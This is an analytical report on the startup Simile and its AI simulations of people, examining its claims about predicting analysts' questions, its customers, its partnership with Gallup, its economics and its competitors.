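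Other questions are harder to predict. Analysts don't ask for information they have just heard, so their questions depend largely on what the remarks leave unclear. They may also want to show that they have done their own research. An analyst who has spent a week talking to the company's suppliers could raise a problem that doesn't appear in any past transcript.

### What Simile says it simulates

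Park described the service on TBPN on February 12, 2026. Simile simulates each analyst who might ask a question, then simulates how the chief executive and chief financial officer might respond. The client can see where the conversation might go and try a different strategy. Park said many of the Fortune 500 companies Simile works with had asked for this. In June he told Sequoia Capital that it was still a common request.

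He did not say whether Simile interviews the analysts. He told TBPN's hosts that he had prepared for their conversation by simulating it, which was possible because so much of what they say is online. Simile could build simulated analysts from call transcripts in the same way. If it does, the founders' study is weak evidence of how well they would work, because the best agents in that study were built from long interviews and surveys. The analysts also would not have agreed to take part, although Simile says it grounds its simulations in consent.

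If the client wants to find out how analysts would react to a draft of its opening remarks, it would also have to give Simile financial results that investors have not yet seen.

Park named no company that has rehearsed a call, either on TBPN or in the Sequoia interview. On TBPN he mentioned CVS and Gallup next, but described other work for both. CVS's white paper mentions rehearsing investors' questions only as something companies can do. The companies that have rehearsed calls are therefore still anonymous, and the account of how well it works comes from Simile, which sells the service.

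### Where the 8-in-10 figure comes from

In the same interview, Park told TBPN that Simile can "predict eight out of 10 questions on average" and added that he meant the actual questions. The next day, Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026) reported that Simile can predict about 80% of the questions analysts ask. It credited TBPN, so both figures come from Park's remark.

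The remark could mean that Simile predicted eight in ten of the questions analysts asked, or that eight in ten of its predicted questions came up. Observer takes it the first way, which is the more natural reading, but then the figure doesn't show how many of Simile's predictions were wrong.

Suppose analysts ask the tea company ten questions, each on a different topic. The table uses invented numbers to compare three lists that its staff could have prepared from.

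| List | Questions on the list | Topics covered | Specific points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list from a simulation | 50 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Short list from a simulation | 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Last quarter's questions | 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Both simulations could be described as predicting eight out of ten questions. But if one prediction covers each topic, staff working from the long list would write 42 unneeded answers, compared with two for the short list. Almost any method would cover eight topics if its list were long enough.

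The bottom row is a baseline, a simple method that a better one should beat. If we count matching topics, the simulation finds only one more than staff could get free from last quarter's transcript. If we count matching specific points, it finds four instead of one, which might be worth paying for. So how useful the simulation looks depends on the matching rule. "What is happening to your margins?" and "Why did margins fall in Texas when sugar got cheaper?" share a topic, but an executive who had prepared only for the first could struggle with the second.

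On TBPN, Park didn't say how predicted questions were matched to real ones, how many questions were on each list, or how many calls the average covered. One of the hosts asked whether a chief executive who gave past transcripts to a general AI model and asked it for likely questions would get only two right. Park replied that Simile models people's values, preferences and tastes, while the big AI labs aim for superhuman reasoning. He did not say how a general model would score. Neither Simile's launch post nor Park's interview with Sequoia Capital four months later gave these details.

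The most useful baseline would be the list of questions that the company's own staff write. They already expect the obvious questions, so the reason to pay for a simulation is to find the ones they would have missed. Simile could predict an average of eight in ten questions without finding any of those.

A fair test would also have to use new calls. As the same host pointed out, language models are often trained on old transcripts, so a model may reproduce a question from its training data instead of predicting it. Simile could record ten predictions before each of 20 calls, and someone who didn't know which method had produced which list could compare the lists with the transcripts. If analysts asked around ten questions per call, the test would have about 200 real questions, roughly enough to distinguish a method that predicts 80% of them from one that predicts 70%.

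### What researchers have measured

Juan and colleagues published an early test of this kind. They collected transcripts of 995 calls by 18 companies, containing 32,115 questions, or about 32 per call. They trained language models on 80% of the data and used them to generate questions for the other 20%.

The models could not process a whole presentation at once, so the researchers built a tool to find the sentences most likely to prompt questions. They reasoned that an executive's answer usually relates to whatever prompted the question. For each answer in the training data, they found the five sentences in the opening remarks that shared the most distinctive words with it. They then trained a second model to identify such sentences in new remarks, before any answers were available.

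They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. Higher scores are better, and 100 means the texts are identical.

| Model that wrote the questions | Given as much of the remarks as it could read | Given the selected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 19.4 | 24.3 |
| LongT5 | 20.5 | 24.4 |
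| FROST | 23.1 | 26.9 |

Selecting the sentences first helped all three models. The best one scored 26.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, not the percentage of questions predicted correctly. If an analyst asks, "How will tariffs affect your gross margin next quarter?", the prediction "How will hiring affect your gross margin next quarter?" would score 89, although it is about something else. "Could import duties soon squeeze profitability?" would score zero, although it means nearly the same thing.

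The researchers also measured variety by matching each predicted question with the real question most like it and counting how many predictions shared the same match. Without the selected sentences, every prediction matched the same real question. With them, 95% of the best model's predictions still did. Juan and colleagues called this an improvement, but in a list of 20 predictions, 19 would match the same real question, which would leave an executive unprepared for most of the call.

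Two of their other measures account for the length of the list. The first averages how closely each predicted question matches the most similar real one, so irrelevant predictions lower the score. The second scores each real question against its closest match on the list. The best system scored 25.8 on the first and 21.3 on the second. Park's figure, as Observer understood it, resembles the second measure, which cannot fall as the list gets longer. Publishing Simile's scores on both would show whether it reached eight out of ten by making many guesses.

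These models are far weaker than today's, so their scores are weak evidence of how well Simile's would do. The researchers also didn't test the simplest baseline, which is to repeat the previous quarter's questions. The study is more useful as an example of how to run the test in public. Its dataset later became the basis of an open contest, *Multiple Question Generation from Presentation Transcripts (MQG)*, which scores teams' questions with ROUGE-L and also has other teams judge them by hand.

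Software can also match questions by meaning. For its study of 192,000 calls, S&P Global turned the text into embeddings, the lists of numbers that the researchers testing personal care products used to compare answers. It then scored how well the opening remarks covered the questions analysts later asked. Simile could compare its predictions with real questions in the same way, as long as it published how similar two questions had to be to count as a match.

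### Would a different script change the questions?

Besides predicting the questions, Park described trying out different remarks and answers, which makes even a good simulation difficult to score. If the simulated analysts ask about margins, the executives may decide to explain margins in their opening remarks. The real analysts then have less reason to ask, and the prediction looks wrong because the client acted on it. To avoid this, Simile would have to run the simulation again with the final script and score only that version.

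The client also never learns what would have happened with the script it rejected, because it can't hold the same earnings call twice. With advertisements, a company can show two versions to two random groups of customers.

*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) describes models that stand in for analysts. They use a company's financial characteristics and the text of its calls to predict analysts' earnings forecasts and how much those forecasts differ. Adding the text markedly improved the predictions. A language model also scored each call from 0 to 10 on six narratives, and those scores alone achieved about 40% of the performance of the full text. Rewriting the executives' remarks and measuring how the predicted forecasts changed made it possible to separate the narratives that sway analysts from those associated with later earnings.

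A company could use this method to compare two drafts of its remarks. The model would predict how analysts will revise their forecasts, but not what they will ask. The predicted change might also be wrong, since no real analyst heard the rewritten remarks.

Later questions on a call often follow up on earlier ones. To imitate this, Juan and colleagues tried two dialogue models that wrote each question based on the last. Both scored about 22, compared with 26.9 for the researchers' best system, which wrote all its questions at once. The models had been designed for different purposes, so the researchers did not conclude that either approach was better.

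### Lawsuits and policy changes

Less is known about the other two uses in Simile's launch post, modeling litigation outcomes and testing policy changes. Observer reported that Simile was already working with clients on litigation forecasting, but did not name a client or describe the method.

The most natural fit would be a mock jury. Lawyers preparing for trial sometimes pay ordinary people to hear both sides and give a verdict, and agents could stand in for them much as they do in a concept test. But the agents in the founders' study exaggerated how much intent makes people focus on blame, so a lawyer relying on them could overestimate how much evidence of intent will sway a jury. Jurors also argue with one another before they decide, which a survey of separate agents would leave out. A sample of the public would be little help in predicting a judge's ruling or a settlement.

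Checking the forecasts would take many cases. If Simile gave 30 clients a 70% chance of winning, it should expect 21 wins, but anything from about 16 to 26 would be consistent with an accurate forecast. Because many lawsuits settle, the ones that reach a verdict may not be typical.

Park's policy examples have mostly been ambitions. When Sequoia Capital asked whether Simile was serving governments, he named questions that simulations might one day answer, such as when bank runs happen and what signals that a democracy is about to collapse. He imagined a single run that takes months and costs $100 million, and said that today's simulations are quick. Latent Space listed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, among the topics of its August interview with him. Agents could predict what people would say they'd do with the money. But if a whole country received it, rents and wages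 might change too, and predicting that would require a simulated economy as well as simulated people.

If the launch post means companies' own rules, the predictions would be much easier to check. A retailer could ask agents how customers would react if it cut its return period from 30 days to 14, then make the change in a random half of its shops and compare the results with the prediction.

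## Who else uses Simile, and is Gallup a customer or a supplier?

CVS Health is the only customer that has published a detailed account of its work with Simile. The evidence about the others is mostly short endorsements on Simile's home page and lists of names from an investor. Gallup, the polling company, supplies participants, helps build agents based on them and is testing how well those agents work. One of Simile's investors also calls it a customer.

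In February 2026, Simile quoted executives from Wealthfront, Suntory, Banco Itaú and Garnett Station Partners. In July, Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026), a post about the firm's second investment in Simile, added Deloitte and Gallup to the list of names. The Star also named Deloitte as a client.

Disney's accelerator, a four-month program for startups, then chose Simile as one of five companies for 2026, according to blooloop (2026). In November, the fan site BlogMickey described the resulting work at Walt Disney World. Simplify's *Simile*, a company profile on a jobs site, reprinted the article.

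| Organization | Industry | Stated use | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | Online investing | Widening qualitative research and finding topics for further study | Its head of user research, on Simile's home page |
| Suntory Beverage & Food | Drinks | Understanding consumers and getting products to market sooner | An executive in its digital and information office, on Simile's home page |
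| Banco Itaú | Banking | Understanding customers, speeding up product work and helping teams agree | Its chief design officer, on Simile's home page |
| Garnett Station Partners | Private equity | Understanding consumers | An operating executive, on Simile's home page |
| Deloitte | Consulting | None given | Index Ventures, an investor, and The Star |
| Walt Disney World | Theme parks | Making visits easier to plan | Disney, in BlogMickey's report |
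| Gallup | Polling | Testing whether agents can predict survey answers | Gallup, though Index Ventures calls it a customer |

Simile's home page also lists Telstra, the Australian phone company. But the executive quoted there works for a joint venture between Telstra and Accenture, so Telstra itself may not be a customer. The executive praised Simile's rigor but didn't mention a specific use.

None of these organizations reported a result that an outsider could check. Suntory described faster product development as a goal, not an achievement. Suntory is Japanese and Itaú is Brazilian, so accuracy figures from studies of Americans may not apply to customers in their home markets. Disney (2026) said that companies in its accelerator receive investment capital, so Disney probably has a financial interest in Simile, as CVS does.

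### What does Wealthfront's "15x" measure?

Only Wealthfront's endorsement includes a number. Andrew Crocco, its head of user research, wrote that Simile "expanded our qualitative research scope by 15x without losing depth". Qualitative research studies people's reasons and experiences, usually through long conversations with a few people.

Crocco did not define "scope", which could mean the number of people questioned, questions asked or studies run. Any of these would measure how much research Wealthfront does, not whether the answers are right. A team that used to interview 20 customers and now questions 300 agents would have expanded its research 15-fold, even if the agents were poor copies of customers. "Without losing depth" is Crocco's judgment, and he gave no comparison with interviews of real customers.

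More interviews can still be valuable, mainly for finding uncommon problems. If a share *p* of customers would mention a worry, the chance of hearing it at least once in *n* interviews is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A team that interviews 20 customers has an 88% chance of hearing a worry that 10% of customers would mention, so more interviews add little for worries that common. Its chance of hearing a worry that only 1% would mention is 18%, rising to 95% with 300 interviews.

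This works only if agents mention rare worries about as often as real customers do. The agents in the founders' study were more alike than the real participants, which suggests they may mention such worries less often. If agents mentioned the rare worry a tenth as often, 300 of them would give a 26% chance of hearing it, not much better than the chance with 20 real people.

Crocco added that the simulated customers help his team find "areas of opportunity for ongoing research". This is a cautious use if the team then checks those ideas with real customers. Wealthfront could test the method by reporting how many of the ideas proved correct.

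### Which departments use it, and for what?

All but one of the endorsements came from people who work on user research, design, digital products or customer experience. Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile's main buyer at CVS leads customer research there. Such departments already commission surveys and interviews, so they can add simulations to familiar work. The other endorsement came from an operating executive at Garnett, a private equity firm. Private equity firms buy companies and try to make them more valuable, so Garnett could be using agents to assess a brand before buying it or to advise one it already owns.

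Nobody from investor relations or a legal department, the people who would help rehearse an earnings call or prepare for a lawsuit, endorsed Simile. The lack of a named customer is only weak evidence that nobody uses Simile for these purposes, because an endorsement doesn't show whose budget paid for the software and companies have good reasons to keep such preparation private.

The evidence about named customers mostly supports the uses closest to ordinary market research and, to a lesser extent, testing digital products. Park told Latent Space that Wealthfront wanted agents to try its product, and BlogMickey reported that Disney was interested in the names and descriptions of its products and in guests' digital experience.

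CVS is still the only known example of a customer using Simile for stocking and display. In October, Park said that CVS had used Simile to study how consumers respond to store layouts, according to Business Insider. He gave no result. None of the customers in the table has said that it uses Simile to forecast purchases, predict analysts' questions, model lawsuits or test policy changes.

### What Gallup contributes

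Gallup's main contribution is access to a probability-based panel. To build one, a pollster randomly selects people from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses, and invites them to join. Each person has a known chance of selection. In an opt-in panel, people volunteer, often after seeing an advertisement, and nobody knows how likely any particular person was to join.

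A pollster that knows each person's chance of being invited can correct for differences in those chances. Suppose it invites one in 10,000 adults in cities and one in 5,000 in rural areas, to hear from enough rural people. It then counts each city resident's answer twice as heavily as each rural resident's, so that the results reflect the whole country. Gallup describes its panel as one of the few in the United States that represent all adults.

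Random selection doesn't guarantee that the people who accept resemble those who decline. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) estimated in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Panel members who agree to a long interview may also differ from the rest of the panel.

A good panel also fixes only one of the two errors in a simulated poll:

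agents − population = (agents − participants) + (participants − population)

Suppose 50% of Americans and 52% of the participants support a policy, but 60% of the participants' agents' responses favor it. Of the ten-point error, two points come from the choice of participants and eight from the simulation. Gallup's sampling helps keep the sampling error small, but it can't reduce the simulation error.

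In February, Simile advertised a platform based on Gallup's panel as "transparent, replicable, and empirically validated", and invited visitors to join a waitlist. The validation it meant may have been the founders' study. Three months later, Gallup was still checking the agents built from its panel.

### The pilot with about 1,000 panel members

Gallup described the project on its *Methodology Blog* in May 2026. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel took part in in-depth interviews starting in fall 2025. The agents were built using the interviews and the members' answers to ordinary survey questions. Gallup calls a collection of agents that specialize in a topic an "agent bank", and it was developing more with Simile on other topics.

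Gallup tests the agents by comparing their answers with those of real panel members. It checks whether the agents reproduce known patterns for individuals, surveys and the population. In early results, the spread of simulated answers for general population estimates was "close enough to approximating human responses for us to warrant continued exploration".

Marlar and Ritter gave no figure for "close enough". They limited the finding to the questions Gallup had tested, and said it applied particularly to questions close to the topics of the interviews. The result also concerns the population as a whole, so it doesn't show that agents match individuals or small groups. It justifies more research, but a product launch would need much stronger evidence.

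The choice of questions could also make the agents look more accurate than they are, because a language model may have learned the results of Gallup's published polls during training. Marlar and Ritter did not say whether the test questions were new or unpublished.

### Five questions Gallup has not answered

Gallup listed five things that it still wants to find out:

- how much accuracy falls as questions move away from the topics of the interviews
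- how much the predictions improve when agents have more information
- how well agents reproduce known patterns across demographic groups
- whether agents perform consistently across question formats and answer scales
- how quickly predictions get worse when the world changes and nobody updates the agents.

If accuracy falls quickly on unfamiliar topics, a company would need new interviews for each subject, and the agents would lose much of their advantage over a survey. The value of extra information is also uncertain, since it helped the founders' agents much more than those in the Columbia study.

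The Pew Research Center, another pollster, has had discouraging results with simulating demographic groups. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), part of the same project, Smith also reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

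Suppose 55% of a bank's younger customers and 50% of its older ones like a new app, but the simulation gives 75% and 35%. The bank might pay for two campaigns when one would be enough.

Errors within groups are also hard to measure. A representative set of 1,000 American adults would include only about 120 Black adults, and a survey of 120 people has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Gallup would need many questions or a larger group to tell a small error in the agents from chance.

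The format of a question can also change the result. In the tests on personal care products, language models did much better when they answered in words instead of numbers.

Gallup is unusually well placed to study how agents' accuracy changes over time, because it regularly surveys the same population. It could leave a set of agents unchanged, ask them and real people the same questions every three months, and measure how quickly the answers diverge. Simile needs to know this because it questions the same agents repeatedly.

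Marlar and Ritter promised to publish the results of the validation, but they do not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. In June, Morris and colleagues reported four experiments that copied popular industry methods, and concluded that digital twins could not replace human respondents in any of the ways they had tried. They published the work through Verasight, a survey firm with an interest in that conclusion. Agents built from Gallup's long interviews might do better, but Gallup has not yet shown that they do.

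### Where Gallup draws the line

Gallup has ruled out using simulated answers in its published population estimates or in place of real people in its tracking research, which follows opinion over time. It also promises to label simulated answers and never present them as human ones.

Gallup sees more promise in using agents to prepare research. They could help test a questionnaire's wording or suggest hypotheses before Gallup surveys real people. If the agents miss a confusing question, Gallup can still catch it in the survey itself, so mistakes at this stage should do little harm.

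Marlar and Ritter also mentioned predicting how hard-to-reach people would answer and how different groups would react to something new. These uses are riskier because they depend on the agents doing well with small groups and unfamiliar questions, and Gallup has not yet established that they do.

### Customer, supplier or both?

Two accounts indicate that Gallup is a supplier. Park called Gallup a strategic partner while explaining to Sequoia Capital how Simile reaches real people through vendors, and The Star wrote that Gallup and other partners supplement Simile's data.

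Gallup's interviews, however, are only a small part of the data that Simile describes. Gallup has reported about 1,000 interviews for its pilot. In July, the Star put the input from all partners at a few million people. By October, Business Insider reported data from more than 40 million, in the article that Simplify reprinted. The higher figure may count everyone the partners can contact, since Park said in August that Simile's panel partners could reach tens of millions.

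The case for calling Gallup a customer is weaker. TBPN Digest's *Simile raises $100M from Index to build society-scale AI simulations* (2026), a summary of Park's February interview, called CVS and Gallup "live customers". It said Gallup used digital panels of its respondents when the real people were unavailable. But the summary gets one Simile founder's first name wrong, so its wording is not strong evidence.

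In July, Index Ventures went further and described the product as "in production, at scale" with customers including Gallup. Two months earlier, Gallup had described a pilot and said it would consider broader uses only if the evidence supported them. Gallup's account is better evidence of what Gallup does, because Index Ventures owns part of Simile and benefits when a famous pollster appears on the customer list. Index's description could still be true of Simile's product as a whole, and Gallup may use the product for internal work such as trying out questions.

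Gallup is also not a neutral judge of Simile's method. It says it is validating the method independently, but the two companies are developing agents together, and Simile's waitlist carries both their names. If they sell those agents, Gallup will have a commercial reason to want good results. It also has a reputation to protect, and publishing the failures along with the successes would show that the testing was independent.

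On the available evidence, Gallup is a supplier and research partner that may also be a customer. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms. Simile could be paying for access to the panel, Gallup could be paying for the software, or the two could be planning to share revenue from clients on the waitlist.

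## How does Simile make money, and whom does it compete with?

Simile sells large companies access to its agents through online software, and builds a panel around the people each client wants to understand. The price depends partly on how many agents are in the panel. "The larger the panel, the higher the price," Park said in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted.

Park told Latent Space that modeling thousands or tens of thousands of people can already produce useful results, and that clients want larger samples so they can focus on any group within them. Simile could instead recruit only the group a client wants, which would require fewer agents but make participants harder to find.

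On the Latent Space podcast, Park described market research as a $100 billion industry. He said the best way to introduce a new technology is to replace existing spending or make it more efficient, but that the larger value would come from better decisions. A client can check any savings against its old research bills, but it is much harder to prove that a simulation improved a decision, because nobody knows how the decision would have gone without it. One of the hosts assumed that Simile quotes contracts worth millions of dollars, and Park neither confirmed nor corrected this.

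### What it could cost to build a panel

Simile has not published its costs, so the following sums are an illustration, not its accounts. At the $60 per participant that the founders paid in their study, 400,000 people would cost:

400,000 × $60 = $24 million

CVS reports a panel of that size, but it probably cost far less because each participant gave only about seven responses. If the participants came from the public dataset that Kolluri and colleagues assembled, Simile may not have paid any of them.

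Shorter interviews cost less but may reduce accuracy. If Simile paid a hypothetical $10 per 15-minute interview, 400,000 interviews would cost $4 million.

Reusing the participants' records saves even more money. The table compares paying 1,000 people $3 for every survey with paying them $10 once and then questioning their agents. These rates are also invented, and the table leaves out software and staff costs.

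| Number of studies | New survey each time | One interview, then agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| 20 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $300,000 | $10,000 |

The agents become cheaper at the fourth study, and by the hundredth the interviews have cost an average of only $100 per study. A panel of the general public could also serve many clients, while a panel of one company's customers may be useful only to that company.

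Reuse matters most when people are hard to find. In Sequoia Capital's *Knowing What Your Customers Want, All the Time*, Alfred Wahlforss, chief executive of Listen Labs, said his company had charged hundreds of thousands of dollars for studies with twenty doctors in eight countries. That is at least $10,000 per doctor. Srikant Narasimhan of CVS told Becker's Health IT podcast that with agents, his team has to find hard-to-find people only once.

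Recruiting partners lower the cost of that first search. If one person in ten qualifies for a study, a recruiter starting from scratch must screen 10,000 people to find 1,000. Wahlforss said repeated rejection also makes people leave panels. A partner that already knows its members' ages, jobs and habits can avoid much of this screening and rejection, although its fee will offset some of the saving.

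Simile also has to pay for computing. An average transcript from the founders' study is roughly 9,000 tokens (word fragments that language models process). Asking one question of 100,000 agents, each with a transcript of that length, would therefore use about 900 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $900, and a survey of 50 questions asked one at a time would cost $45,000. The same survey of 1,000 agents would cost $450. These costs help explain why Simile charges more for a larger panel, though it could reduce them by using shorter records or asking several questions at once.

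Costs rise faster when agents talk to each other. If every pair in a group of 1,000 agents talked once, there would be 499,500 conversations. Huxiu's article *AI开始预测人类* ("AI begins to predict humans", 2026) lists the cost of complex interactions among the industry's main obstacles.

### Fivefold growth from an unknown base

Bain Capital Ventures, an investor in Simile, wrote in July that the company had increased its revenue fivefold in the five months since its launch, but did not say how much revenue it started with. Bain also reported that Simile had more than 50 employees and had run tens of millions of simulations for Fortune 100 companies.

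Fivefold growth in five months is about 38% a month, but it could mean that annual revenue rose from $1 million to $5 million, or from $10 million to $50 million. Simile's $2 billion valuation would be 400 times revenue in the first case and 40 times in the second.

Daily Research News Online reported that the number of simulations came from Simile itself and that the clients were in healthcare, financial services and media. It is unclear what counts as one simulation. If each agent's answer to each question counts, 100,000 agents answering 200 questions would be 20 million simulations. The total could therefore come from a few large surveys or from thousands of separate projects.

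As of early December 2026, Simile had not published its revenue, prices, number of paying customers or renewal rate. Simplify also notes the lack of audited revenue, retention and contract data. This is normal for a private company, but without these figures outsiders cannot check the growth claim or the promise that simulations are cheaper than ordinary research.

Renewals would be the most informative of these figures, because a customer that renews has had time to compare predictions with results, while a new customer may be buying because of a demonstration. If clients signed one-year contracts, growth in the first five months can't include renewals.

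### Rivals that skip the interview

Aaru, a startup valued at nearly $1 billion, builds simulated populations from public and licensed data instead of long interviews. Huxiu describes Aaru's approach as faster than Simile's and more focused on relationships within groups, and names McDonald's and the consulting firm EY as users.

In August 2025, EY asked Aaru to recreate a survey of 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets. Aaru says it built simulated investors from censuses, financial institutions' data and social media, and saw the survey's results only after finishing its simulation. The survey took six months and cost at least $1 million, while the simulation took a day. On 53 single-choice questions, the survey and simulation results had a median Spearman correlation of 0.90 and differed by an average of 7.1 percentage points per question.

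A Spearman correlation compares rankings. For a question with *n* possible answers, and no ties, it is:

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

Here *d* is the difference between an answer's rank in the survey and its rank in the simulation. If a question has five answers and the simulation swaps two neighboring ones, the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. It is 0.90 whether the swap is between fourth and fifth place, which is harmless, or between first and second, which means the simulation gets the most popular answer wrong. EY presents the result as a "90%" correlation, which readers could easily mistake for 90% accuracy.

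The average difference better shows the size of the errors. If it is an average across the possible answers, the total variation distance would be about 0.14 for a question with four answers and about 0.18 for one with five, just over the maximum of 0.15 that Park considers strong evidence. That is respectable for a simulation without interviews, and keeping the results hidden from Aaru made the test more convincing than an ordinary back-test. But both companies benefit from a good result, and it would be more informative if compared with a simple baseline, such as the answers to similar questions in an earlier survey.

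Huxiu reports that Aaru's forecast of the 2024 US election was wrong, and cites this as evidence that reproducing the past is different from predicting the future. One miss in a close election proves little, because a candidate correctly given a 55% chance of winning will still lose 45% of the time. But an election is a stricter test than the EY survey, because it shows what people did and not only what they told a researcher.

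Artificial Societies, a British startup, focuses on how people influence one another. Clients give its agents a product, a brand or a marketing plan and watch how they discuss it. According to Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed it, the company started in October 2024 and co-founder Patrick Sharpe had worked in applied behavioral science. In its launch post, the company promised to simulate "high-value audiences". To judge such a product, a buyer would need to know whether messages spread among the agents as they do among real people, not just whether the agents match individual survey answers.

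The Star also listed Helm and Rehearsals as competitors.

### Rivals that already question real people

Listen Labs started with interviews and is adding simulation. Its AI interviewer holds video calls with real people, and it can recruit them from an audience of 30 million. Wahlforss told Sequoia Capital, an investor in Listen Labs, that the company had completed a million interviews, and the person interviewing him said it served 20% of the Fortune 500. Customers include Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and the clothing brand Chubbies, which learned from the interviews that one of its shirt materials was uncomfortable against chest hair. A panel of agents would probably have missed this unless someone had already complained about it in an interview.

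Listen Labs threatens Simile's speed advantage. Wahlforss said that clients can get input from real people within five minutes, while CVS waits 15 to 30 minutes for results from its agents. A full study takes longer than getting the first few replies, especially if suitable participants are hard to find. Even so, a company with an urgent question about ordinary consumers may not need a simulation.

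Listen Labs can also collect data more cheaply. Its clients pay for interviews, which it can then use to build simulations, whereas Simile has to collect data on people before it can sell agents based on them.

The evidence for Listen Labs' simulations is thin. Wahlforss said they predict people's answers to certain questions with 95% accuracy "in some cases". His example was a simulation that picked the more successful of two conference talks when ChatGPT picked the other, but a random guess would be right half the time. To test its model, the company removes an answer from a person's record and asks the model to predict it. It also asks for things that can't be inferred from the record, such as the name of the person's dog, which a good model should flag as unanswerable. Simile could test its planned confidence model in the same way.

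Wahlforss was more cautious than Park about what simulations can replace. He would use a simulation to choose a line for a small billboard but would still interview people about a Super Bowl advertisement. He was also skeptical of simulations in which agents interact, because small errors can compound.

Simile, Aaru and Listen Labs have all reported accuracy figures, but the figures measure different things:

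| Company | What its simulated people are based on | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simile | Interviews, surveys and behavior of individual participants | Agents' answers and people's answers, by an unstated measure | 85% to 99% |
| Aaru | Censuses, financial data and social media | Rankings of answers in a simulation and a survey | Median correlation of 0.90 |
| Listen Labs | Interviews with individual participants | Predicted answers and answers removed from the record | 95% in some cases |

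A buyer can't rank the three companies from these results. To compare them, it could give each the same 20 unpublished concept tests and count how often each picks the concept people preferred.

Simile also competes with established research firms. Qualtrics, which sells survey software, and NielsenIQ, which runs the BASES forecasting service, both offer synthetic respondents. They already have large clients and years of human survey data. BASES also has a record of past launches to calibrate its forecasts, which Simile would still have to build. But the older firms have a reason to move slowly, since cheap simulations could replace surveys they now charge for.

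### How long could Simile's advantage last?

Bain Capital Ventures argues that Simile stands out because each of its agents corresponds to one real person, while most rivals prompt a general model with a demographic profile. The founders' study supports part of this argument, since agents based on interviews predicted individuals' survey answers much better than agents based on demographics.

But many clients want to know which idea a group prefers, not what each person in it will say. The simulated customers in the personal care study ranked products well when given only demographics, and Aaru came fairly close to EY's results without interviews. Simile has not published a comparison that shows how much its interviews improve an ordinary concept test. If the improvement is small, clients may choose whichever service is cheapest.

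Better general models could also weaken Simile's position. Park told Sequoia Capital in June that current models had "sort of plateaued" at simulating people. He later told Latent Space that leading general models reach about 50% to 60% for the general population and sometimes only 20% to 30% for niche groups, compared with a goal of 85%. He did not say what these percentages measure. In the founders' study, simulating people from demographics alone gave a normalized accuracy of 76%, a much smaller gap than Park described.

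The same study also casts doubt on the plateau, because the interview agents improved when the researchers switched to a newer general model. Given only demographics, the newer model still did barely better than always picking the most common answer. Better general models therefore seem to make interviews more useful. This helps Simile's data business but reduces the value of its own model, because Listen Labs or any other company with interviews can use the same general models.

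Rivals can easily copy some of the training data. Kolluri and colleagues released their dataset, models and code. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes another model, trained partly on 63 published studies in psychology and management. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, observed that the founders' papers read almost like a product roadmap, which rivals can also follow. Simile's own experiments, in which people receive what they buy, would be harder to reproduce.

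Having more agents does little to protect Simile from competitors. MatrAIx, a research project led by Harvard and MIT, has already created 8.3 billion AI personas, according to Huxiu. The personas followed their assigned traits in 91.5% of controlled tests, but that doesn't show they can predict what anyone will do, because they are combinations of traits, not copies of real people.

Large clients could also build their own panels. Paying 1,000 customers at the founders' rate would cost $60,000, and the company could start by giving their interviews to an existing general model. Training the model on the company's past research could then improve the results. Kolluri and colleagues found that training on 10% of an experiment's data reduced errors for new participants by 13%. Shopify has been developing its own simulation of online shoppers, called SimGym. PYMNTS reported that U.S. Bank tests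 its messages on synthetic audiences but didn't say whether the bank built them.

A company that does this work itself would face several problems. Its customer list leaves out people who buy only from its rivals. Wahlforss said that customer records are often disorganized and that rules may prevent a company from emailing its users. The company would also have to handle consent and keep checking the agents' accuracy. Many companies would rather pay a supplier, but Simile's target customers are among those best able to do the work themselves. CVS, for example, has its own researchers and about 90 million customers.

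Simile may keep such clients because leaving would be inconvenient. CVS adjusts its agents with its own data, and its researchers have learned to use the product. If CVS switched suppliers, it might have to repeat much of that work, though less of it if the contract lets CVS take the adjusted agents with it.

Agents also go out of date. CVS Health says companies must watch for drift and recalibrate their agents as people or services change. Suppose Simile keeps a panel of 100,000 people and pays $10 per interview. If each interview stays useful for two years, Simile needs 50,000 new ones a year, costing $500,000. If each lasts only six months, it needs 200,000 a year, costing $2 million. Stable traits such as risk tolerance may last much longer, but a patient's illness or opinion of a pharmacy can change within weeks. So finding hard-to-reach people once, as Narasimhan hopes to do, may not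 be enough.

Having to renew its interviews could help Simile as well as cost it money. If old interviews stayed accurate, a rival could catch up by building one good panel, and clients would have less reason to keep paying. The advantage goes to the company that can keep interviewing the right people at the lowest cost if interviews go out of date quickly. Simile collects data from tens of thousands of people a week. At 20,000 a week, it would need almost a year to reach the million interviews that Listen Labs has already reported.
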